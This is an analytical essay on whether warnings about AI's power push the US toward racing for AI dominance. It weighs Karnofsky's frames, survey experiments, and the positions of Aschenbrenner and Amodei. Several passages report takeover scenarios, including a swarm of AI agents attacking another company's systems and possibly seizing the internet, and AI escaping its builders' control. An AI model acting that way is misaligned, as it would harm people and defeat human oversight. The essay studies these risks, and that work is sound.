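# Do Warnings of AI's Power Strengthen the Case for US Dominance and Speed Up Development?

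## The argument and what it assumes

For about two decades, researchers and campaigners have warned that AI could become powerful enough to endanger humanity. Most of them want governments and companies to build it more carefully, and some want nobody to build it. Some critics, and some of the people who issue the warnings, think the warnings backfire. They argue that a government that hears how powerful AI could become will decide that its own country must have it first, and development will speed up.

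Ben Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, presents this as a forecast about the United States. He discusses groups that campaign for limits on AI, such as the Center for AI Safety and Pause AI. If they convince the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, he argues, the government "will not simply regulate AI to a halt". It will drive the research forward for military purposes, as it has done with every powerful new technology whose importance it recognised in the past hundred years. He expects many people now at private laboratories to continue their work under the military.

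The officials in this forecast believe that AI is too dangerous for private companies, but they do not act as if it were just as dangerous when they control it. The forecast is also less clear about speed than it first appears. If the military takes over the same research with the same people, the work will not necessarily go faster. Landau-Taylor thinks it will, largely because he believes earlier warnings already sped up the field once by inspiring the founders of the leading AI companies. He lists no cases to support his generalisation about a century of American practice.

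Most of the warnings concern superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for the stage before it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Usage is loose, however, and Landau-Taylor has found people applying the term to anything from a nearly omniscient machine to a chatbot that seldom makes things up. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its builders' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it.

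Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. This training takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which gives governments a way to control it. Chip export controls restrict which countries may buy the most advanced AI chips, and the United States aims its controls mainly at China.

At the end of 2026 no company claims to have built a superintelligence, but some people in the field expect one soon. Rendall and colleagues write that AI programs that write software already play a crucial part in engineering new AI systems. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that experts think superintelligence may arrive as early as 2027. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* carried a similar statement from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Wang was reacting to an Anthropic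 mathematician's claim, still unverified, to have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's chatbot Claude.

Wang's statement is a good example of a warning, meaning a public or private statement that AI could become extremely powerful and dangerous, made by someone who wants more care. A warning combines a power claim, that AI could give whoever has it very great economic or military strength, with a danger claim, that AI could harm everyone, including the country that builds it. Wang said that coming models could dramatically accelerate research in fields including biology, weapons and economics, and that humanity might lose control of the models. A defence official can take the point about weapons seriously and ignore the one about losing control.

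### Five premises

For the forecast to come true, and for the warnings to be the reason, five things have to hold:

1. Warnings persuade decision-makers that AI could be very powerful.
2. Decision-makers accept the power claim more readily than the danger claim.
3. Whoever accepts only the power claim concludes that their own state must lead.
4. The demand for a lead speeds up development.
5. The speeding-up exceeds any slowing that the same warnings cause, and would not have happened anyway.

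Someone who gave each of these premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, would give the whole argument about a one-in-three chance. This doesn't refute the argument, because any campaigner ought to be troubled by a one-in-three chance of hastening what they want to prevent. But the premises are of different kinds, and it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for all.

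The argument assumes that warnings cause people to believe AI will be powerful. Officials who believe this may have learned it from using AI, from company salespeople or from their own armed forces, and in that case the warnings did not persuade them.

People who warn about AI have themselves asked whether those officials take in the power and miss the danger. Holden Karnofsky, who has funded much of their work, contrasts a "competition frame" (who builds it first?) with a "caution frame" (will haste make everyone lose?). But some people who want the United States ahead do see the danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that AI could escape human control. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that he also held, in the same essay, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. A government that believes both may race because it expects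 its rival to race regardless. Warnings could therefore feed a race even if the second premise is false.

The step from "AI is powerful" to "we must lead" rests on a familiar picture of world politics. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), states have no authority above them and cannot count on help from others, so they guard their strength relative to their rivals. If AI can automate labour and dominate an enemy in war, no such state will willingly leave it to another. The pressure to lead is strongest where people expect a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals, perhaps permanently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014, and *counter considerations on ai arms races* treats the possibility of such an advantage as the first thing an advocate of racing has to establish. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing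 to AGI*, observe that without it, losing the race is much less frightening. Extravagant claims about AI's power might therefore alarm officials more than modest ones do.

President Trump has drawn the conclusion. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but the slogan is not evidence that a warning about AI's power led him to this view.

*A Race to Extinction*, in Harvard International Review, argues that the mere perception of an arms race is likely to accelerate already risky AI development, because each side feels pressure to outpace the other. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, adds that us-versus-them talk wins government support at home and gives China a reason to join the race, which can push the first country to go faster still. But a state can also keep its lead through containment, which means slowing its rival, for example with export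 controls on chips. These controls need not make American laboratories any faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count such measures as part of racing, which is a reasonable definition, but a government could adopt them without changing the pace of its own development.

The last premise requires two comparisons, which a hypothetical example can illustrate. Suppose warnings lead to new military funding, which makes a dangerous system arrive six months sooner, and to testing rules, which delay it by nine months. The net effect of the warnings is a three-month delay. Now suppose the funding would have come anyway, because of commercial ambition and rivalry with China. The counterfactual effect of the warnings, meaning the difference they made compared with a world without them, is then the full nine-month delay.

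There is reason to take that possibility seriously. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the view of AI as a contest between nations has come to dominate the debate since 2022, and that officials and AI firms use it strategically to resist regulation. People with such motives do not need safety campaigners to tell them that AI matters. This premise is probably the hardest of the five to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings.

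### Who makes the argument

This worry predates the lobbying. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two leading campaigners in 2013 whether raising awareness might inspire people to speed up the research. One of them ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. He says both already knew the "arms race" objection and granted that it could plausibly happen, but neither gave him an argument that the benefits would outweigh the harm. This account rests on his memory of a conversation twelve years earlier. He also concedes that he and others had imagined a sprint against foreign projects on the scale of the Space Race, when in fact American companies ended up competing for profit.

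People who warn of AI's power also voice this worry, and they attribute the problem to misunderstanding. *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises world leaders to decide whether to rush towards superintelligence before they discuss what to do with a safe one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that discussing its uses too early makes superintelligence look like a prize, when they consider it "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp". Leaders who believed that the first builder gets to decide what it does would, in their view, enter a "suicide race". In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, from the same supplement, they call for treaties that ban both governments and companies from building it. Such treaties would rule out the kind of military project Landau-Taylor predicts, but a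 government could accept the warning and still reject the treaty.

Landau-Taylor opposes the AI safety movement, the loose coalition of researchers, donors and campaigners behind most of the warnings. He sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon. He also thinks delay would be useless or harmful, because American institutions are in decline and would handle the matter less well later. Commenters on a forum repost of his essay, *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, replied that most people who want delay want it for technical work on making AI safe, which accumulates over time whatever happens to institutions. That is a sound answer to his case against delay, but it does not address the forecast that the warnings will bring no delay.

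In 2023, many AI executives and engineers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*, the economist Tyler Cowen thought the statement "more likely to generate backlash than assent". But backlash alone would not start a race, because a government that dismisses the claim about AI's power along with the rest of the warning has no new reason to speed up development.

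Other critics regard talk of all-powerful AI as hype. The journal *Nature* made this argument in a 2023 editorial, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group. "The spectre of AI as an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations," the editors wrote, because each wants to benefit from the machine and control it. They added that the spectre also benefits technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating them. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied to the editorial and counted the journal among critics who want to set aside the question of existential risk or defer it to the distant future.

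Later writers have suggested how the hype might cause acceleration. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about AGI concern a future so distant and undefined that almost nobody can check them now, yet they make that future look unavoidable and acceleration look legitimate. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, give a more concrete account based on risk thresholds. Engineers of dangerous systems traditionally work to a level of risk above which somebody has to act, and in a democracy the public and its representatives have a say in setting it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have used a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks to set looser thresholds of their own, and that armed forces adopt unreliable AI faster as a result. Their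 account describes faster military use of existing systems, which could happen without bringing superintelligence any closer.

The argument that the power claim backfires requires only that officials believe the claim, not that it is true. The harm critics foresee depends on what they themselves believe about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think a race would end with everyone dead, while the hype critics think it would end with bad software in weapons and infrastructure, and public money spent pursuing a fiction.

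### Three neighbouring claims

The backfire argument is about what causes the rush to develop AI, which is a separate question from whether racing is wise. Many people hold that racing is unwise. Rendall and colleagues give three reasons: the United States might lose the race, the race might lead to war, and the winner might lose control of the result. All three could be true even if warnings had never influenced any official, and warnings could also start a race that turned out well.

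Others say that AI companies exaggerate the danger for profit, because a product that might end the world sounds worth investing in. *Nature*'s editors came close to combining the two complaints, but either can be true without the other. A company's exaggeration may attract investors without moving governments, and a professor with nothing to sell may set off a military programme by giving an honest warning. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement, under *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, that executives' ability to raise money by talking about danger may affect how far to trust them but has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

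Finally, some people think the United States ought to lead in AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote one proponent for whom the greatest single risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance in it and the West does not. Someone who thinks this can accept all five premises and still welcome the warnings, because making Washington hurry does some good in their view. Calling the effect a backfire assumes that the hurry is bad, or at least that the people who gave the warnings did not want it. Bauschard takes a middle position. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and he wants democracies strong enough to deter aggression, but he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories,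 energy and alliances.

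## Do audiences accept the power and miss the danger?

Karnofsky (2023), who has spread many warnings about AI, gives the most detailed account of how one can misfire. *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* describes a person who wants a friend to worry about AI, and so must convey both that AI could become extremely powerful within their lifetimes and that building it in haste could be dangerous. The person has to start with AI's power, because the friend will not worry about a machine that seems feeble. But the claim about power is also easier to understand, and the friend accepts it before taking in why haste is dangerous. The friend then concludes that the right people or countries must build AI first, and sets out to help them do so as fast as possible.

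Speakers can't keep an audience from accepting AI's power and missing its danger simply by starting with the danger. Someone who doubts that AI could ever outwit a government has no reason to listen to an argument about AI escaping a government's control. A listener who misses the danger at first may still accept it later, and the harm depends on what happens in the meantime. A voter who takes a year to accept it does very little damage, but an official may have signed a budget by then.

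### Why Karnofsky expects the competition frame to win

Karnofsky had set out his two frames earlier, in *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021). People who take the caution frame fear that haste will make everyone lose, so they want more trust between the major powers and want governments and investors to stop investing so heavily in AI research. People who take the competition frame care most about who builds powerful AI first, so they want to speed up its development in less authoritarian countries, or in laboratories whose leaders they consider wise.

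He expected people to overrate the competition frame, mostly for psychological reasons. He thought people get more excited about helping the good side beat the bad side than about sparing everyone a disaster with impersonal causes, and that they are too sure who the good side is. Speeding up a favoured laboratory is lucrative and exciting work, which urging restraint seldom is. People easily fear falling behind a frightening rival, while an AI system with its own objectives sounds to them like science fiction. These guesses are plausible, but he offers no studies to support them.

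In the same essay on his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky put "serious weight on both frames". He also conceded that a person in the caution frame, though aware of the danger, might favour haste now so that one country gets far enough ahead to take its time later.

He worries especially about people in and around governments, above all in national security. He thinks government culture is obsessed with staying ahead of other countries, and imagines an official reasoning, "If AI is dangerous, we've gotta build it first". He thinks the same culture takes comparatively little interest in dangers that threaten the whole world at once, such as pandemics. That may be because officials whose job is to keep one country stronger than another have less reason to focus on a danger that would hurt both equally, since it wouldn't change their relative strength.

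Karnofsky says he has seen something like his story happen "in multiple significant instances", but that he shouldn't give specific examples. His account deserves some weight because he knows this world well and the admission is awkward for someone who spreads warnings himself. But nobody else can check whether the listeners really missed the danger, or whether they would have built AI without hearing from him or his colleagues.

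Karnofsky nonetheless rejects the view that raising awareness has done more harm than good. In a footnote on Cold Takes, he says that if nobody had tried, there might be more time before dangerous AI arrives, but almost nobody would know about the risks or be working on them. He judges that this would be worse on balance. He may well be right, but he is comparing all the warnings with no warnings at all. A campaigner deciding what to say next has to compare one kind of warning with another, and Karnofsky thinks some kinds are much riskier than others.

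### When "dangerous" sounds like "powerful"

Karnofsky lists messages that he would rather people did not spread in isolation. Some stress only that AI will be enormously important and may come soon. Others say that AI is dangerous without explaining how, or focus on the risks that are easiest to understand. Although these warnings are meant to frighten people, he thinks they can also cause trouble because "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful and important".

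A weapon is worth having because it is dangerous, so a general who hears of a dangerous new explosive will probably ask how to get some. Similarly, an official who hears only that AI is dangerous learns that it can do great damage but not whom it would harm, so the vague warning works as a claim that AI is powerful.

The claim that AI could harm the people who build it has a different implication, because the first country to build such a system is also the first to be exposed to it. Karnofsky includes this claim among the messages he recommends instead, because he thinks it supports moving slowly and working together. It would not persuade every official. Some will trust their own engineers to be more careful than the rival's, and others will assume that the rival will build the system anyway, exposing everyone whatever their own country does.

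Vague warnings can also leave people with a poor idea of why AI is dangerous. If these people see an easy problem solved, they may conclude that the danger was overrated and call for AI to be developed at full speed.

Campaigners still have a practical reason to talk about the easy risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that those about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health raise concern more readily. Several of them work for campaigning organisations, so they have a stake in finding messages that work, but no obvious stake in which messages those are. If they are right, the messages that best rouse the public are close to the ones that make Karnofsky uneasy. A finance ministry that hears AI will replace millions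 of workers also learns that AI can do their work.

Karnofsky changed how he wrote because of this problem. He called his series "the most important century" partly because he expected such a long time frame to be less exciting to the people who worried him most. He discussed AI systems with dangerous aims before discussing how soon powerful AI might arrive, and he accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them. He doesn't claim to have got all the trade-offs right, and nobody has measured what his readers took away.

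### Experiments on the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

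Their results also bear on Karnofsky's story. The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. The third experiment also showed a rise of 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but this was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. So the headlines had a small effect, and people took in at least some of the danger.

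Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. They could give a higher rating because AI now seemed stronger or because it now seemed harder to control, so the ratings don't separate these two claims. In the second experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also asked how powerful people thought AI was and whether they supported policies to govern it. Those answers would come closer to testing the first two premises, but the article does not report them.

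The third experiment offers some support for the idea that people find the danger harder to believe. Participants thought AI was less capable of causing an existential catastrophe than of bringing benefits or doing immediate harm. However, the benefits in the survey were not military, and a person can expect AI to improve medicine without wanting the US to develop it before China.

Race messages were the subject of an older experiment. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for a report published in 2019, several years before ChatGPT, and GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes what they did. (GovAI is a research group that studies the governance of AI.) Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A control group read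 nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

- A senior National Security Council official said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk said that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning, and spoke of using AI for the good of all people rather than to destroy civilisation.

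Respondents then rated two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

Only the Musk article made a measurable difference. According to the chapter, it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. But GovAI's *Executive summary* says that support fell "slightly", so the percentage probably makes the effect sound larger than it was. The official's call to stay ahead of China did not raise support for investment, and Hawking's appeal did not change views on either policy.

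This is mildly encouraging for people who issue warnings, because a message about danger made readers more cautious and a message about winning did not make them more favourable to a race. But the danger Musk described was a war between two countries, which is much easier to picture than a machine that nobody can control. The experiment also leaves out the step that matters most in Karnofsky's story, when people first learn that AI is powerful, because everyone, including the control group, had already read in the opening text that great powers were spending billions on AI weapons.

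The respondents did not see arming and negotiating as opposites either. On average they weakly agreed with both policies, and many people apparently want both. The correlation between the two answers was close to zero, at −0.05. Among those who had read the Musk article it was still weak, at −0.12, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*.

The finding most favourable to the backfire argument comes from a survey rather than an experiment. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States and China. Respondents judged how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. Jungherr and his colleagues expected people who saw AI as risky to be less supportive, but found the reverse. Each extra point of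 perceived risk on a seven-point scale went with 0.10 points more support for military AI, after adjusting for perceived benefits, attitudes to military force and several other factors.

The effect is small. Someone at the top of the risk scale would be about 0.6 points more supportive than someone at the bottom, compared with 2.7 points for perceived benefits. The direction is still striking, and Jungherr and colleagues offer two explanations, which a survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish. Some respondents may worry about AI because they see it as powerful, and may think their own country needs it because other states are already developing it. Alternatively, a high risk score may simply mean that a person considers AI important.

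Unlike Karnofsky's friend, these respondents may well have seen the danger. The risk questions covered losing control over people's lives and existential threats to humanity, as well as unemployment and the manipulation of voters. People who scored high on risk agreed that AI is dangerous in several ways, yet they were still slightly keener on giving it to the armed forces. If the explanation about other states is right, their reasoning resembles a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint but races because it expects the other to race. Teaching such people more about the danger might not change their minds.

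*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who see AI as risky also tend to want more regulation of it. But a person can consistently want strict rules for companies and advanced AI for the army, so a government can't infer much about public support for an AI race from a poll showing alarm about AI.

### Safety or the lead

Polls give different impressions depending on whether people are asked about American leadership alone or have to choose. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults. Of these, 43 per cent called it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in developing AI, 34 per cent called it somewhat important, and 22 per cent called it not too important or not important at all. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54 per cent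 called it extremely or very important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Older people cared far more than younger people.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) portrays the public as more determined. In a survey of 2,000 people in spring 2025, 72 per cent rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or higher out of 10, and 37 per cent gave it a 10. But the question involved no trade-offs, so respondents could give every desirable thing a high score.

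In RAND's survey, people who said they were more familiar with AI applications, such as chatbots and self-driving cars, cared more about US leadership but were no more or less worried about China taking the lead. RAND infers that many Americans want to seize the opportunities of a promising technology. If so, the wish to lead that the first premise attributes to warnings may come from ordinary use of AI, although the survey did not ask who had heard any warnings.

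When pollsters ask people to choose between AI safety and keeping the US lead, they tend to choose safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. Most preferred stricter rules even if that could hand the lead in AI to China. Even with this trade-off spelled out, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. But in the firm's March 2025 survey, most voters had also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's development. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll with a similar result, but a coalition of creative organisations that campaigns on AI and copyright paid for it.

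A poll by America's New Majority Project, a political group, suggests how some of this support could shift. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33 per cent of respondents preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. The group calls this a 14 per cent increase on their first answer, presumably meaning 14 percentage points. The poll had no comparison group, so part of the change may come from asking the same question twice with a leading prompt in between. Even if the message about China caused the whole increase, two-thirds of respondents still did not choose maximum speed. A warning that AI might escape control could have had a very different effect.

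### Officials

Karnofsky's fear was mainly about people with some say in decisions such as how fast the Pentagon buys AI, and much less evidence exists about them than about the public. The best experiment on officials and AI messages is *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, for which Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information, and some only described the think tank. Compared with the plain description, stories raised engagement by 34 per cent and expert information by 28 per cent. Offices engaged equally with ethical and economic framings.

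That last result is weak evidence against the idea that officials ignore everything except national advantage. But engaging with an email shows only interest, and a legislator can be interested in a claim without accepting it. State legislators also don't run defense or foreign policy, so they are the wrong officials for testing Karnofsky's worry.

Research on federal policy looks worse for people who warn about AI. *Setting the Agenda for AI*, which studied federal policy documents and policymakers' public statements, found that social and ethical questions received a good deal of attention. But it describes their treatment as "partially superficial" and absorbed into concern about economic innovation and geopolitical competition. *Looking through a policy window* similarly found that advocates of AI ethics were remarkably successful in getting their subject discussed, but that the government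 added it to a traditional strategic approach to innovation.

This comes closest to documentary support for the second premise. Officials heard a call for care, repeated it, and kept their existing priorities. But the call was about the social and ethical effects of AI, and warnings about loss of control might influence policy more or less than it did. Policy documents also contain only what an administration chose to publish, so we can't tell from them whether the officials who helped write them privately feared losing control of AI.

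The claim that national security officials accept AI's power but miss its danger rests mostly on Karnofsky's unnamed cases and an analogy with AI ethics. Given that evidence, it is hard to justify giving the claim much more than a 50% chance of being true.

No published experiment appears to have measured whether officials retain the claim that AI is powerful but drop the claim that it is dangerous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers a partial model. It randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages, including a summary of the safety worry by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article that avoids the subject, and compared their reactions. Researchers could do the same with military officers and civilian officials, perhaps at staff colleges, where many of them are in one place.

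Each official would read one of five texts of equal length: an article about an ordinary AI product, the power claim alone, an unexplained statement that AI is dangerous, an explanation of how AI could escape its builders, or a full warning combining power and danger. Half of each group would also read that Chinese laboratories are close behind. The officials would then answer separate questions about how much military advantage the first country would gain, how likely it would be to lose control of its system, and whether China would race regardless. They would also divide a fixed budget between faster development, export controls, safety testing and negotiation. The researchers would repeat the questions and the budget exercise two months later. They would need about 250 officials per text, or 1,250 in total, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation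 between any two texts, and more to test whether the paragraph about China changes the effect of a particular text.

If Karnofsky is right, officials who read the full warning would still believe in the military advantage two months later, but would have forgotten most of the part about losing control and would spend more of the budget on speed. Clearer explanations of the danger might then help. But officials might instead remember both parts and spend more on speed only if they expected China to race. Then a clearer explanation would help little, and evidence that China was willing to hold back might help more.

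## How a belief in AI's power becomes a case for US dominance

Some of the best-known advocates of an American lead think AI could endanger everyone, and they want the United States ahead partly for that reason. They don't fit the third premise, which describes someone who accepts that AI will be powerful, misses the danger, and concludes that their own country must lead.

Their case also needs more than a belief in AI's power. A Norwegian minister could be certain that superintelligence will determine the course of the next century without concluding that Norway must build it first, since it has little hope of doing so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* lists four beliefs usually behind the wish to race: that someone can build AGI soon, that controlling it gives a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's safety depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival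 is racing or soon will. Warnings about superintelligence often supply the first two. The other two are about foreign governments, and American officials had views on China long before anyone warned them about AI.

### What makes a lead decisive

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, defines a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough for "complete world domination". Having the best AI is not enough by itself to meet that definition. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, acknowledges in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a country can fall behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles and make up for it with other strengths. But he thinks no other strength could make up for falling behind in superintelligence.

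This is true only if the leader's AI is far more capable than the rival's. The leader also has to turn that difference into military or economic strength before the rival catches up, and stop the rival from catching up by copying or stealing the technology.

Aschenbrenner illustrates the value of a large lead with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with military technology 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each year would bring at least ten years' worth of new weapons, so a lead of two or three years would be as large as the coalition's. He thinks such a lead would even let its holder find and destroy a rival's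 nuclear weapons, for example by tracking submarines with better sensors. He adds that if AI improved fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough.

The coalition, however, had already built its weapons and trained its soldiers to use them. Bauschard objects that a better AI model does not by itself produce drones, because people still have to source the minerals, build the factories and organise the military units. But Aschenbrenner argues that robots would do much of the manufacturing, and that the first superintelligent systems might cripple an enemy's forces by hacking alone. He may be right, but a government that planned on this would be relying on machines that nobody has built.

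Aschenbrenner is far less confident that the United States can prevent theft. In 2024 he thought China could easily steal the key algorithms from American laboratories, or even the weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. With a stolen copy, China could set AI to work on improving AI, and might overtake the United States by taking less care. A single theft can do more damage the more a lead of a few months matters. He therefore wants the laboratories to tighten their security urgently, which would protect the American lead without speeding up anyone's research.

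### From power to a lead

Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence the "most powerful weapon" that mankind has ever developed. He predicts "extreme safety risks" once AI starts to improve itself rapidly, because engineers will have to control systems much cleverer than they are. He also fears that superintelligence will help people invent new means of mass killing, which terrorists or North Korea might obtain.

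Aschenbrenner argues that AI's power is a reason for an American lead, partly because of what a dictator could do with it. A coup or an uprising could always bring down the dictators of the past, but one with an obedient robotic army and police force might rule for good. He says he favours democracies because he trusts them to correct their mistakes, not simply because their values are better, and he doesn't know what the right values are.

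He also expects treaties to fail. He reasons that if Washington and Beijing come to fear AI, they will also see that falling months behind could leave them behind permanently, so each will be tempted to break any agreement in secret. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, under which the first country to cheat could gain enormously.

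Aschenbrenner's view is bleaker than Karnofsky's because it implies that two governments could fully understand the danger and still race. But his argument depends on a government being able to cheat unnoticed for long enough to win, which is hard to take for granted when training takes enormous numbers of chips.

Amodei reached a similar position from a more hopeful starting point. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is mostly about AI's benefits, such as cures for diseases, but it also proposes an "entente" of allied countries, a plan he credited to a draft from RAND. As Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarises it, the allies would scale up their AI quickly while keeping the most important chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Countries that refused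 would face a superior military equipped with AI. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's own security interests.

Amodei made the power claim most plainly two weeks before President Trump's second inauguration, in a Wall Street Journal article with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) wrote that AI would probably become "the most powerful and strategic technology in history" and told the incoming administration that it had a chance to establish a "historic advantage" for the United States and the free world. Karnofsky worried that listeners would arrive at the competition frame by themselves, but this article presented it to readers directly.

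Amodei's danger claims are at least as strong. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and named AI companies, by implication including his own, as the next tier of risk. By September he was more worried about losing control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) discussed an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents on another company's systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet.

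In the same essay, Amodei used the danger as a reason for the United States to lead. According to a passage Bauschard quotes, Chinese projects would run the very risks that American companies "are carefully preventing", and if they escaped those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. If careless developers can harm everyone, it matters that careful ones build powerful AI first, but this supports US leadership only if American companies are more careful than Chinese ones. The incident that alarmed Amodei happened at an American company, and he says similar, less severe ones have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

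The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China, comes closer to the person the third premise describes. Its 2024 annual report recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in *Against racing to AGI*. The commission thus compared AI to the atomic bomb in power and implied that the US needs a lead. The recommendation does not mention that AGI might harm the country that acquires it. Still, one sentence of advice to Congress is weak evidence of what the commissioners privately feared, and we can't tell from it whether a warning had persuaded them of AI's power.

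Some military writers do acknowledge the danger. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, calls for the "Free World" to win the race to AGI and to avert existential risks that any winner would still face.

### A lead that pays for caution

Some advocates of a lead want it so that the United States has room to slow down. Aschenbrenner thinks developers may need to delay for something like six months while AI is rapidly improving itself, or to devote much of their computing power to safety research. He expects the United States to race ahead regardless if China is only two months behind, for fear of what China would do with superintelligence. He thinks a two-year lead would let the United States give up part of that lead and take the time it needs.

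Amodei made the same case in September 2026. He wanted democracies to keep their lead as large as possible to provide "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively", as quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. By pacing he means improving AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up, without halting progress.

Both men would save most of the time for the later stages. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the AI models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks people can learn far more from today's models, and that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

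A person can fully believe the warnings about AI's power and want an American lead in order to act on them. But whether the lead would help with that depends on how large it is, who can decide to use it up, and what China does in the meantime.

#### How large a lead?

Bauschard reports that Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, and simple arithmetic supports this. If the United States is seven months ahead and halves its speed while China keeps its pace, the gap shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after fourteen months. In that time American laboratories make the progress they would otherwise have made in seven months, so they gain seven months for safety work. Stopping completely for seven months would gain them the same amount of time.

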